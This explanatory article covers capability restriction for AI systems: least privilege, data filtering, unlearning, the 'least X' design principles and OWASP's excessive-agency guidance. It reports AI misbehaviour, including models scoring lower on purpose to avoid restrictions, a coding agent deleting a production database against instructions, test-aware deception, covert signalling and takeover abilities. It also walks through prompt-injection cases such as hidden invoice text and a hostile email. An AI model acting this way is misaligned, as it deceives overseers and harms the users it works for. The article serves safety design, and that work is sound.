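# Capability restriction: keeping AI systems as weak and narrow as their task allows

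## What capability restriction means

Capability restriction is the practice of limiting an AI system's abilities to what its task needs. For example, a company might use an AI system to find the supplier, amount and due date on each invoice and enter them in a ledger. Such a system is often built on a general language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a text and answer questions. The model can usually also write software and explain how viruses infect cells, which the task doesn't require. A developer who restricts the system's capability tries to supply one that reads invoices well and can do little else.

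A restricted system can be narrow, with no knowledge of whole subjects, or weak, with only modest skill at anything. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, include both among the ways to avoid hazardous abilities. Suppressing a model's abilities in a high-risk subject limits its generality. Using a less intelligent model for easy work limits the intelligence of the system used, and they point out that people often ask chat systems for simple facts or summaries, which don't require the best model available. They also propose limits on autonomy, which are much older than language models and confine what a system can affect directly.

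### Least privilege

In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), a short memo about an early operating system, Saltzer credited David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the idea that a program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule to users as well as programs, writing that each should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave two main reasons in the passage, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reprints. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper use of a privilege less likely.

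Suppose the invoice reader is an ordinary program that may read one folder and nothing else. On the operating system OpenBSD, a programmer can arrange this with a command described in OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page. When the program starts, it requests read permission for the invoice folder, and the operating system then hides the rest of the disk from it. If the program tries to open the payroll file, the operating system reports that no such file exists, and if it tries to overwrite an invoice, the operating system denies access. The program can then lock its permissions, after which any attempt to widen them fails. An attacker who takes over the invoice reader through a flaw can use it to read invoices but not to open the payroll file. The manual warns that programs "misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear", so the programmer has to know in advance what the program will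 need.

Saltzer argued in his memo that a system should make unneeded connections impossible, not just remove existing ones, because somebody has to check every possibility left open. In Multics, for example, the command interpreter ran outside the most privileged layer of the system, so anyone verifying the program scheduler did not have to check whether the interpreter might overwrite the scheduler's main table. Saltzer had found no case in which the principle seriously conflicted with the system's purpose, and he attributed most violations to short-term programming convenience or a lack of guidance.

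The current glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, still defines *least privilege* as a rule about access, which restricts access privileges to the minimum that the assigned tasks require. Capability restriction applies the same rule to an AI system's abilities.

### Capability, permission and inclination

The word "capability" can confuse people who read about both computer security and AI, because it often refers to what a system is permitted to do rather than what it is able to do. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a capability is an unforgeable ticket which proves that its holder may use some object in the computer. IBM's documentation page *Least privilege* also means permissions when it says that software modules should receive "the minimal capabilities needed to accomplish their intended task". Even Casper and Mindermann's guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan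 and carry out tasks with little supervision, says that developers should scope an agent's "capabilities" to the current task, but the measures it lists are mostly limits on tools, files and network access.

In most AI research, a capability is an ability. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stricter definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability to do something only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is unclear what trying means for a program, but in practice testers use better prompts, extra tools or further training to draw out what the system can do, and count the results as capabilities even if the system doesn't normally show them. The "trying" condition is needed because a system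 may score low on a test for reasons other than a lack of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when experimenters told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their use.

Permission is what a system may reach or act on. The 2026 report divides it into access, such as an internet connection or a cloud computing account, and authorisation to take particular actions, such as running code or making a payment. Both lie outside the model, so an operator can change them without altering it.

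Inclination is what a system tends to do with the abilities and permissions it has, and is usually called "propensity" in the technical literature. Alignment is the work of making a system's behaviour match the goals and values people intend for it.

Capability, permissions and inclinations can vary separately. Suppose the model inside the invoice reader can write malicious software, but it has no internet connection and its developer has trained it to decline such requests. Its permissions and inclinations are limited, while its capability is intact. If the operator later connects it to the internet, the only remaining safeguard is its inclination to decline. A model that never learned to program couldn't write the software even with an internet connection and a clever request. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to examine a model's propensities and its "affordances",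 roughly the opportunities its surroundings give it, as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating what a model can do separately from what it is inclined to do. According to the paper, alignment depends on context, because an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. The paper argues that some things, such as detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal, should be unavailable in any context. Its term "capability control" is broader than capability restriction because it also covers filters and limits on tools, which leave the model's own abilities unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier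 used the term "stunting" for limiting the abilities themselves.

### How a language model gets its abilities, and where a developer can limit them

A language model acquires many abilities together through training, whereas an operating system grants access file by file. No single line of the model's code corresponds to virology or to programming.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts what comes next in text gathered from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. According to the 2026 report, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of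 millions of dollars. A model has to learn some programming to predict the next line of a computer program well, and some virology to do the same for a virology paper, so it acquires both abilities without anyone asking for them.

Developers can restrict a model earliest by controlling its training text. They can remove chosen material from a large collection before training, which is called data filtering. They can also decide which abilities they want and collect only text that teaches those, which Siddiqui and colleagues call curation. Both methods restrict an ability before the model has learned it. Filtering is difficult because developers have to identify almost all the material that gives rise to an ability. If the model learns the ability anyway, the remedy with filtering alone is to train again on a corrected collection, at considerable expense.

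The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the invoice reader, these might be several thousand scanned invoices with the correct ledger entries. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape a model's general behaviour, by rewarding answers that people prefer and showing it examples of declining harmful requests. By this stage, the model probably already has the ability that developers want to restrict. Refusal training changes how the model responds when someone asks it to use that ability. Unlearning is more ambitious and aims to remove the underlying knowledge from the model.

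Restricting a model by subject requires separating the forget domain, which the model should not master, from the retain domain, in which it should stay competent. For the invoice reader, virology could go in the forget domain, while arithmetic, currencies and the suppliers' languages belong in the retain domain. Dual-use subjects, which serve both harmless and harmful ends, are harder to place. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology in a more general model, where the same knowledge helps with developing vaccines and with making pathogens.

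Finally, the developer builds the model into a system that people can use. In the 2026 report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The developer can add filters that block certain questions before they reach the model and certain answers before they reach the user. The developer can also give the model standing instructions to discuss only invoices, or withhold tools so that it can't run a program even if it writes one. Some of these limits are firmer than anything training provides, because training only makes behavior more or less likely. A rule enforced by ordinary software can sometimes guarantee that a model never reaches a bank account. None of these limits changes the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever abilities it has.

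### Removal and suppression

Two AI systems that read invoices may both fail to help when someone asks for a computer virus, one because its developer trained it to refuse and the other because it never learned to program. In the first system, the ability is suppressed, which means it is hidden but still in the model. Removal means the model lacks the ability, so it can't be brought out.

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the methods by whether they suppress an ability or remove it. Filters around a finished model can only suppress an ability, and the same is true of techniques that adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Training on examples of refusal or on human preferences also mostly suppresses. Data filtering and some kinds of unlearning are meant to remove abilities, although researchers have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that can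 later re-emerge. Most tests are poor at distinguishing suppression from removal, because they record whether an ability appeared and cannot show that it is absent.

Removal can also be undone, since someone with suitable material can teach a model what it lacks. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training this takes. A model might even recover part of a missing ability without new training, by combining harmless facts it kept or by learning from text in a user's prompt.

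How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, users send text to the developer's computers and receive text back, so the developer can keep the filters in place, watch for abuse and fix weaknesses after they are found. Suppression is still far from secure. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. But an attacker has to work through the developer's interface.

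An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run it and train it further. A person who downloads it can leave out the filters and weaken or remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the ability measured. Siddiqui and colleagues regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models, because it is the only one of their three layers that does not depend on the user leaving the safeguards alone.

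### Misuse and misalignment

Capability restriction is meant to reduce two dangers, and they differ in where the harmful intention comes from, if there is one at all.

Misuse is harm that a person causes with the system's help. Casper and Mindermann recount a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic that someone had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. A restriction against misuse has to hold against a human opponent who can rephrase a request, split a harmful job into innocent-looking parts or, if the model is open-weight, retrain it. It covers the abilities that criminals or hostile states would want and those that would let a novice carry out an attack.

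The other danger is that the system itself acts harmfully, against the wishes of the people who built or use it. A system that tends to act this way is misaligned. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) mentions a coding system that erased a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Such behaviour need not be malicious. The 2026 report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent, in a simulated environment, to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The training had rewarded going to that spot as much as collecting the coin, and the agent learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate.

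The abilities that matter for this second danger are partly different. The 2026 report's list of abilities relevant to a loss of human control includes deceiving people, evading oversight, making working copies of itself, and using information about its own training or about whether it is being tested. A person planning a crime might have little use for a model that can recognise a test, but a misaligned system with that ability could behave well only while its developers were checking. Programming skill matters for both dangers. A criminal can ask a model for code that breaks into a computer, and a misaligned system with permission to run code could use the same skill to disable the software that monitors it.

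## Deciding whether to restrict: the argument for least capability

A company that needs an invoice reader could take a general model, train it to decline harmful requests and leave its other abilities alone. That is usually less work than restricting the model. The argument for restricting it anyway is that a system cannot do harm beyond its abilities, and nobody can yet verify what it is inclined to do with the abilities it has. Each ability the task doesn't need therefore adds risk without benefit, and the developer should leave it out.

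In *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, an essay about large language models (LLMs), Casper (2023) argued that AI systems in high-stakes settings should know what their application requires "and nothing more". Such systems can still have broad abilities, which many applications need. An image generator, for instance, can be useful without being able to produce fake pornography of real people. One of Casper's main reasons was that restricting a system protects against failures nobody has foreseen. Suppose a criminal hides a line of tiny text in an invoice, instructing the model that processes it to write a program that copies the company's ledger. A developer who expected the trick could train the model to ignore such text. But if the model can't program, the attack fails even if the developer never thought of it.

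### What a missing ability prevents

It is almost true by definition that a system cannot do harm beyond its abilities, but removing an ability prevents only the harm that requires that ability. The agent that ignored the moved coin needed no dangerous skill to go wrong, and an invoice reader that cannot program can still enter the wrong amount.

The claim also applies only to a system acting alone. A chemist who lacks one step of a recipe needs very little from a model. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a proposal for building safe specialist systems, Drexler (2015) warned that people could combine safe components into a risky whole. Engineering teams and market economies already achieve broad results by combining narrow specialists.

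Abilities can also grow after a developer measures them. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a system that uses strong AI research skills to build social skills it lacked. The notes list six abilities that Bostrom thought especially important for a system trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A developer worried about misalignment has reason to restrict AI research skill first, because a system that keeps it may be able to regain the others.

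*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists ways to stunt an AI system, including running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory and restricting the information it receives. Bostrom doubted that a lack of information would contain a superintelligence, meaning a system with far more general intelligence than any human. Even if it had no sensors and was given only facts about peptide chemistry, it might use the choice of facts to infer the state of human science, the instruments chemists use, how those instruments are made, and something about the brains and societies behind them. It might learn more by examining its own source code and circuits. Bostrom concluded that it would be imprudent to rely on withholding information as the main check. Limits on hardware or on particular faculties could still help during development, for example by slowing a system's progress so that its builders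 could test it at several levels of ability.

Drexler was more optimistic about withholding knowledge, because much of what people know depends on historical accident and cannot be deduced. A system that has never been exposed to any human language cannot guess whether its users speak Chinese or English, let alone work out the vocabulary. The same applies to most of biology. But Drexler conceded that when a system has samples of everyday knowledge about the world, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much more it could infer.

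Language models raise a more ordinary version of Bostrom's worry, because they keep a great deal of knowledge after any restriction. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model that has unlearned particular chemical synthesis routes may reconstruct them from the harmless chemistry it retains. A developer therefore has to consider what a model could work out as well as what it can recall.

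### Too weak to be useful

Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting an AI system. It might work out how to make itself more intelligent and so escape control if it is stunted too little, but it becomes "just another piece of dumb software" if it is stunted too much.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to find a safe level between the two for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities like a person's. They call a system artificially stupid at a task when its developers deliberately limit it to match human performance. Video game designers do something similar when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, which shows players where the attack is coming from without hurting them. This only hides an ability, because the program could still aim perfectly. For safety, Trazzi and Yampolskiy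 also wanted limits on the machine itself.

They proposed these limits by comparison with the human brain. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because a compressed copy of the text of English Wikipedia takes about 12. Working memory would hold only two or three items at a time. The system would take about a tenth of a second to process a complex image, as people do, and it would take longer to make decisions with more possible outcomes. Its developers would forbid it to rewrite its own code, and might encrypt the code to make that harder. They would also build in some human biases. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long plans will take, would spoil an attempt to seize power. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object, would discourage hacking.

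Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged several weaknesses in their proposal. A machine that thinks no faster than a person could still think better. The brain may also use its operations inefficiently, so a machine limited to the same number of operations might achieve more. On the other hand, such heavy limits might prevent a system from ever showing general intelligence. Preventing it from changing itself could also conflict with keeping it open to correction. They also warned that the biases could cause irrational behaviour. A system whose planning fallacy makes it misjudge plans for a takeover would presumably also misjudge plans for building a bridge.

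A developer who can only turn a system's intelligence up or down as a whole is unlikely to escape Bostrom's dilemma. Drexler proposed building systems that are narrow but extremely capable, such as superintelligent theorem provers or designers of hypersonic aircraft. His method assumes AI that can already build better versions of itself. Its developers first direct it to produce the smallest program that can still learn well. Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest program leaves them out, along with any detailed plans about the outside world. The developers then teach each copy of this program one subject and record everything they supply. The aircraft designer, for example, would learn about heat, structures and airflow, but not about language or politics. After each job, the developers can restart from a saved copy so the specialist doesn't accumulate information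 from its work.

A fairly weak system is useful enough for reading invoices, so that task doesn't need such an elaborate scheme. The dilemma is much more serious for a system that designs vaccines or looks for security flaws, because the task requires the dangerous ability. The developer can still remove the system's other abilities, but safety then depends on how the system is inclined and permitted to use the one that remains.

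### Inclinations that nobody can verify

Someone who hires an agent to find a house can't easily tell how many houses the agent looked at or how hard the agent bargained. IEET, a technology ethics institute, uses this example in a summary of Bostrom's chapter to introduce the problem of controlling AI. The owner of an AI system has a similar problem, and the system may also become more competent than the people supervising it.

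Good behavior during tests doesn't prove that a system is safe. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recount Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently intelligent system has a reason to behave well during tests whether its aims are friendly or hostile. A hostile system would wait to act on its aims until its supervisors no longer threatened it. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) added that such deliberate deception may not appear in weaker systems, so developers might get little practice in dealing with it. Siddiqui and colleagues note that monitoring could fail if models hide their true intent.

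The difficulty affects tests of ability too, since a model that scores badly on purpose looks like one that lacks the skill. The argument for restriction depends on abilities being easier to check than inclinations, and they seem somewhat easier. A developer who controlled the training text knows what the model never saw, and a tester can measure tamper resistance by trying to teach the model the missing skill. If the attempt fails, that is evidence that attackers making a similar effort would fail too. By contrast, a model's good behaviour in a thousand test conversations may reveal little about how it would behave in situations the testers didn't think of.

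When the concern is misuse, the argument doesn't depend on doubts about the model's own aims, because it is the user who intends harm. Siddiqui and colleagues consider the objection that a fully aligned model would refuse to help criminals, so separate limits on its abilities would be redundant. They reply that attackers can exploit a model's reliance on context, since a virologist and a terrorist can send exactly the same words. They want developers to treat hard limits as a separate goal because those limits would remain in place if the model's judgement failed.

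They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance that models lose in safety training, and they cite models that refuse harmless requests as evidence. Developers currently train for alignment and capability control together, so it is hard to measure how much each reduces performance. If the conjecture is right, it somewhat weakens their case, because the extra protection would cause most of the performance loss. Their argument is strongest for knowledge that is harmful in nearly every context, such as ways to make a pathogen more lethal, and much weaker for programming, which millions of people use for ordinary work.

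### Abilities the task doesn't need

Some unneeded abilities are hardly worth removing. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, by Yunis, Huo and colleagues, studied ways to make a deployed model answer only questions that suit its purpose and reject others, such as requests for poetry. A poem from a model meant to read invoices might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't endanger anyone. The claim that every unneeded ability adds risk is true only if we count risks close to zero, so a developer needs a way to decide which abilities are worth removing.

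One answer comes from *Minimality principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. It concerns the first very advanced AI systems, for which any extra power would mean extra danger. The principle is to choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the system, even if another plan has fewer risky-looking actions. Suppose a city asks such a system to reduce traffic deaths. The system could redesign the worst junctions, which involves explosives and heavy machinery but mainly requires knowledge of engineering. Or it could run a campaign to change how every driver behaves, which involves only messages but would require the system to be very good at predicting and influencing people. By the minimality principle, redesigning the junctions could well be the safer choice.

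Arbital applies the same idea to how a system searches for solutions. Suppose the invoice reader's goal is to get suppliers paid on time. If it searches only within bookkeeping, it might sort invoices by due date or flag a missing order number. If it searches every domain it knows about, it might also consider impersonating a manager to hurry an approval, or breaking into the bank's software. Arbital treats searching all domains as dangerous but sometimes necessary. In the suggested design, most routine operations would search a single domain. Wider searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit them in advance and check the results before the system continued.

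This design limits when a system uses an ability but doesn't remove it. It also assumes that the two kinds of search are separate operations. In an ordinary language model, the same weights hold what the model has learned about bookkeeping and about impersonation, and there is no obvious place to put the permission check. A developer can get closer to the principle by leaving out the knowledge that makes the wider search dangerous.

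Leaving knowledge out of a model can also cause harm. A reader commenting on Casper's essay hoped that models could lose the tendency to manipulate people but keep their understanding of manipulation. The reader cited a well-known trick in which a user invokes a dead grandmother to get forbidden information out of a model. A model that knows nothing about manipulation would be easier to fool. Likewise, an invoice-processing system that has never learned about fraud might accept a forged invoice that a more knowledgeable system would have flagged.

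Doing a task includes doing it safely, so an invoice reader needs to know about fraud. The principle of least capability doesn't require a system to be as ignorant as possible. But this argument depends heavily on the developer's list of what the system needs, which may be incomplete. OpenBSD's manual warns of the same problem with permissions, though an operating system at least returns an error when a program tries to open a file it isn't allowed to use. A language model that lacks the knowledge it needs may just give a wrong answer. Even systems built for a single task have often had exploitable flaws, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. A developer who removes an ability therefore has to test the remaining system on difficult cases as well as typical ones.

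### Where the software analogy holds

Least privilege works in software because permissions are separate items that an operating system can list, grant, revoke and enforce from outside, regardless of how the program behaves. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) describe a privilege in secure engineering as a clearly defined action that someone is authorised to carry out. They point out that applying the rule to machine learning first requires dividing what a system learns into privileges of this kind.

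Nobody has a complete list of a language model's abilities. The ones people can name overlap, and the model can apply them to tasks its developers never considered. In Yudkowsky's example, nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for one works for the other. The example is extreme, since colour makes no difference to driving. Virology and bookkeeping have much less in common. But even the invoice reader needs to follow rules with several conditions and keep track of quantities, and both skills are also useful for writing programs. Yunis and colleagues observe that single-purpose applications still need general language understanding.

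A closer parallel is a security control that NIST calls "least functionality". Open Security Architecture's *CM-07 Least Functionality* calls for organisations to configure systems to provide only "mission essential capabilities". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-7 Mappings* recommends that organisations consider removing unnecessary software and, where feasible, give each component a single function. Uninstalling a server's email program removes something the server could do, so it resembles capability restriction more than changing permissions does. But the email program is a separate set of files, so an administrator can delete it and expect the database to keep working, whereas a developer who removes a model's ability to program can't be sure what else will get worse.

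Stadler and colleagues proved that a related kind of least privilege is impossible in many realistic cases. In the case they studied, a person wants an online service to analyse a photo, for example to judge whether the face in it is smiling. The person's device sends a numerical summary instead of the photo, and this summary should reveal only the answer. The researchers measured a summary's usefulness by dividing how often it leads to the right answer by how often a blind guess would. If half of all faces are smiling and the summary leads to the right answer 90% of the time, its usefulness is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8.

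They measured leakage in a similar way. An observer tries to guess some other fact about the photo, once from the summary together with the answer and once from the answer alone. Leakage is the ratio between the two success rates, for whichever fact gives the highest ratio. Stadler and colleagues proved that leakage is at least as great as usefulness, provided that no photo rules out any possible answer. That condition is realistic when people can disagree about whether a face is smiling. In the example, the summary must make some other fact at least 1.8 times as easy to guess. If the photo determines the answer, the device can avoid the problem by sending only the answer.

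The theorem shows that "only what the task needs" can be an impossible standard for a learned system, even when it sounds reasonable. In an earlier practical example that the paper cites, features that a system had learned for recognising gender also revealed a person's race. The theorem concerns information that leaks from data, so it doesn't prove that a model with one ability must have others. It also doesn't show that anybody would mind revealing the leaked fact.

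Saltzer's distinction between making unneeded connections impossible and removing existing ones carries over from software to AI. Casper similarly distinguishes a whitelist, where the model keeps only the abilities its developer chose, from a blacklist, where it loses only the ones its developer named. A whitelist is closer to least privilege and offers some protection against dangers nobody has listed, but it is harder to apply to a model that has already learned from the whole internet.

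The damage-limiting argument for least privilege also applies to capabilities, although limits on capabilities are less exact. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the objection that knowledge in a large model is too spread out to remove without damaging its general reasoning. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that a restriction is still useful if a harmful ability then takes more resources to recover, because most attackers have limited resources. In this sense, a restriction on a model is more like a lock that a determined burglar can eventually open than like a missing file permission. When the task needs an ability, the developer can still apply least privilege in its original form by restricting what the system may access.

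### Systems that other people build

Yudkowsky objects that a restricted system does nothing about unrestricted ones. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one won't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. Bostrom similarly argued that if one project stunts its system, some other system could still become superintelligent, perhaps slightly later.

Yudkowsky thinks the first developers of AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. To give a rough idea of the power required, he uses the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he doesn't advocate this. He argues that no system weak enough to be safe could carry out such an act, because if one could, people could probably work out how to do it themselves, and they haven't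 managed to.

That reasoning is open to doubt, because people fail to do many things for lack of time and money even when they know how. Many limited systems could check software for flaws or watch for dangerous experiments, at a scale nobody could afford to staff with people. It is also hard to prove that no safe system could ever be enough. Drexler expected temporary safety measures to give researchers more time to study long-term control and to let them experiment with advanced systems, and he thought restricted systems might help solve the control problem itself. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, grants that limiting an AI's abilities may only delay matters until a less careful developer overtakes the careful one, but adds that a controlled AI could help people reach a more stable situation in the meantime.

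None of this gives the company a reason to leave hacking skills in its invoice reader, since an unrestricted invoice reader wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI either. Besides putting competitive pressure on the company to drop the restriction, other developers affect how much it achieves. A criminal who wants malicious software can use another model that has the skill, so the protection against deliberate misuse depends partly on how many developers restrict their models. The protection against hidden instructions in an invoice doesn't depend on other developers, because an attacker using that method is limited to the abilities of the company's own system.

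## Choosing the narrowest system that does the job

The narrowest system that does the job sometimes contains no AI. If every supplier used the same invoice form, a short script could copy the total from the same box on each one. Anyone who can program could read the script and see everything it does.

Real invoices vary too much for that, so the company needs something more flexible for at least part of the job. To find out how flexible, the developer first describes the task's inputs, the outputs it should produce and which mistakes would be serious. The developer uses this description to list the abilities the system needs and, separately, the permissions, then splits the task into parts and chooses the least general method that works for each. Without the split, the whole system would have to be capable enough for the hardest part. For example, the system needs a trained model to read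 a crumpled scan but only arithmetic to check that the amounts add up to the total.

Delegation Risk Framework's *The Family of "Least X" Principles*, an online guide to building AI systems out of limited parts, ranks the ways to build each part from least to most general. Hard-coded rules are the least general, followed by ordinary algorithms, which follow explicit steps but can handle varied input, and then small models fine-tuned for one task. General models that developers constrain with detailed instructions and tests rank higher, followed by general models without such constraints. Systems that learn their own strategies by trial and error or modify themselves are the most general. The developer starts with rules and moves up only when the simpler options can't do the job. According to the guide, most parts are likely to need nothing more general than a small fine-tuned model, and if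 a part seems to need a general model, the developer should first try to split it further.

The order also runs from easiest to hardest to check. Programmers can read ordinary code, and for a few critical pieces they can prove mathematically that it behaves as specified. A general model can apply what it knows to situations that nobody thought to test. Testers can cover a much larger share of the relevant cases for a narrow model than for a general one. The guide claims they can cover every case, but even scanned invoices vary too much for that.

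### A worked example: checking for injection flaws

Suppose the company also runs a website where suppliers type in an invoice number to see whether the company has paid it. The website's program puts the number into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use, and sends it to the database. If the program inserts whatever the visitor types, an attacker can type a piece of SQL instead of a number, and the database may run it. The attacker might see other suppliers' bank details or delete a table. Programmers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as data. The company wants a checker that finds where its programmers forgot to do this.

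The checker reads the code that a programmer proposes to add to the website and lists the lines where a visitor's text could become part of a command. Missing a flaw is much worse than a false alarm. To find these lines, the checker has to parse the programming language, recognise database commands and trace where each piece of text came from. It doesn't have to write software, attack a website or hold a conversation. It needs permission to read the proposed code and post a verdict, but no access to the database, the internet or the live website.

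The guide uses a checker of this kind as an example and ranks the ways of building one. It rejects training a system by trial and error to detect flaws and simply asking a general model whether the code is secure. A general model with detailed instructions and a large set of known flaws for testing is acceptable. Ordinary code that parses SQL and looks for dangerous patterns is better, and a parser with formally proved security properties is best.

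The simplest method still has to work, though. One of the guide's examples is a hard-coded rule that rejects any SQL containing "DROP TABLE", the command for deleting a table. The rule is perfectly predictable, but it would miss an injection that reads bank details.

For the company, a parser could find every database command in the new code. An ordinary algorithm could then trace back from each command to check whether a visitor's text can reach it, which settles most cases. Sometimes the text passes through a function that a programmer wrote to clean it, and the algorithm can't determine whether the function works properly. It can flag these cases for a person to review. If there are too many to review promptly, the developer could train a small model to put the most likely flaws at the top of the list. The model only orders the list, and a fixed rule blocks the code until someone has dealt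 with every flag, so the model's mistakes can delay the review of a flaw but can't let it through.

A short script can run these steps in order, so the checker doesn't need a model to coordinate them. A coordinator is the riskiest kind of component, according to the guide, because it has access to more of the system than other parts do and can influence all of them.

Some tasks are hard to give to a narrow system. Nobody can write a formal specification for inventing research hypotheses, and ordinary code would only list familiar patterns. The guide allows a general model here because the aim is novelty, the model cannot act on its ideas, and other components evaluate them. The developer restricts the model's permissions rather than its abilities.

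### The "least X" principles

A developer can minimize many things besides generality. The guide's main table extends least privilege to ten dimensions, and the table below applies them to the injection checker.

| Principle | What it limits | For the injection checker |
|---|---|---|
| Least intelligence | Reasoning ability | Enough to trace text through code |
| Least privilege | Access rights | Reads proposed code and posts a verdict |
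| Least context | Information about the wider system | No supplier data or details of the live site |
| Least persistence | Memory between runs | Starts afresh with each piece of code |
| Least autonomy | Action without human approval | Can block code, but only a person can clear a flag |
| Least scope | Subjects and types of input | One programming language and SQL |
| Least surprise | Unpredictable variation in output | Same code, same verdict |
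| Least connectivity | Communication with other components | Sends results only to the script that runs it |
| Least observability | Knowledge of itself and its surroundings | No clock, and no sign of whether a run is a test |
| Least compute | Processing power | A fixed limit for each run |

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Start* turns several of these principles into questions to ask about each component. For least intelligence, the question is "Is this the dumbest implementation that works?"

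The principles have much less authority than the security rule they extend. According to Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen was the main author and produced about 100,000 words in a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's language model Claude. Experts have not reviewed most of the material in depth, and nobody has validated its recommendations in working systems. Delegation Risk Framework's *5-Minute Introduction* describes a bot that answers questions from a company's documents. Ordinary code finds the relevant documents, a small fine-tuned model writes the answer, and ordinary code posts it. The division is sensible, but the bot's 56 dollars of monthly risk, like the framework's other numbers, is illustrative rather than measured. The principles are useful mainly for reminding developers of things they might forget to limit.

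Considering the dimensions separately helps because a strict limit on one can compensate for a loose limit on another. In the guide's example, a component that writes software needs high intelligence. To compensate, it can read only the specifications, it keeps no memory between jobs, and a person reviews its code before anyone uses it. A component that verifies security needs only moderate intelligence, but it has to see how the live system is set up and can reject unsafe code on its own.

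Some of the guide's principles are less effective than it suggests. It recommends settings that make a model give the same output for the same input, because a component could otherwise pass hidden signals by varying its output, for example by alternating between two phrasings in its summaries. These settings let an investigator replay a suspicious run, but a model could still send signals by consistently using one phrasing for documents that mention a security flaw and another for the rest. The guide also suggests strict time limits, on the theory that elaborate deception takes time. But careful work also takes time, so a security checker that has to answer within half a second, as in one of the guide's examples, may miss flaws that a slower one would find.

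*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) makes a more formal argument for limiting autonomy and context. It models a designer who delegates risky decisions, such as whom to treat, to an AI system whose aims may not match the designer's. The designer can limit how often the system chooses treatment and how informative its data are. In this model, the best limits on information restrict some kinds more than others. For instance, the designer might let the system learn who would benefit from a treatment but restrict what it learns about who would be harmed. This is probably because a hostile system could use precise knowledge of harm to choose its victims.

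### Excessive agency

Developers have more established guidance on permissions from OWASP, an open community of security specialists known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers language models that can take actions through other software. It defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. The usual causes are too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

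OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer gives it a ready-made extension that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker then sends an email telling the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker, and the assistant does so. The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that only reads mail, which would have removed the unneeded function. A read-only login would have removed the unneeded permission. Requiring the user to press "send" on each message would have limited the assistant's autonomy.

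A tool's permissions can allow more than its function requires. A program that recommends products may have a tool meant only for reading a database, but if the tool logs in with an account that can delete records, a mistake or attack might delete them. OWASP advises giving the account read access to the product table and nothing else. It also warns against open-ended tools. If a model needs to save a file, the developer should supply a tool that writes files, because a tool that runs any system command could do far more.

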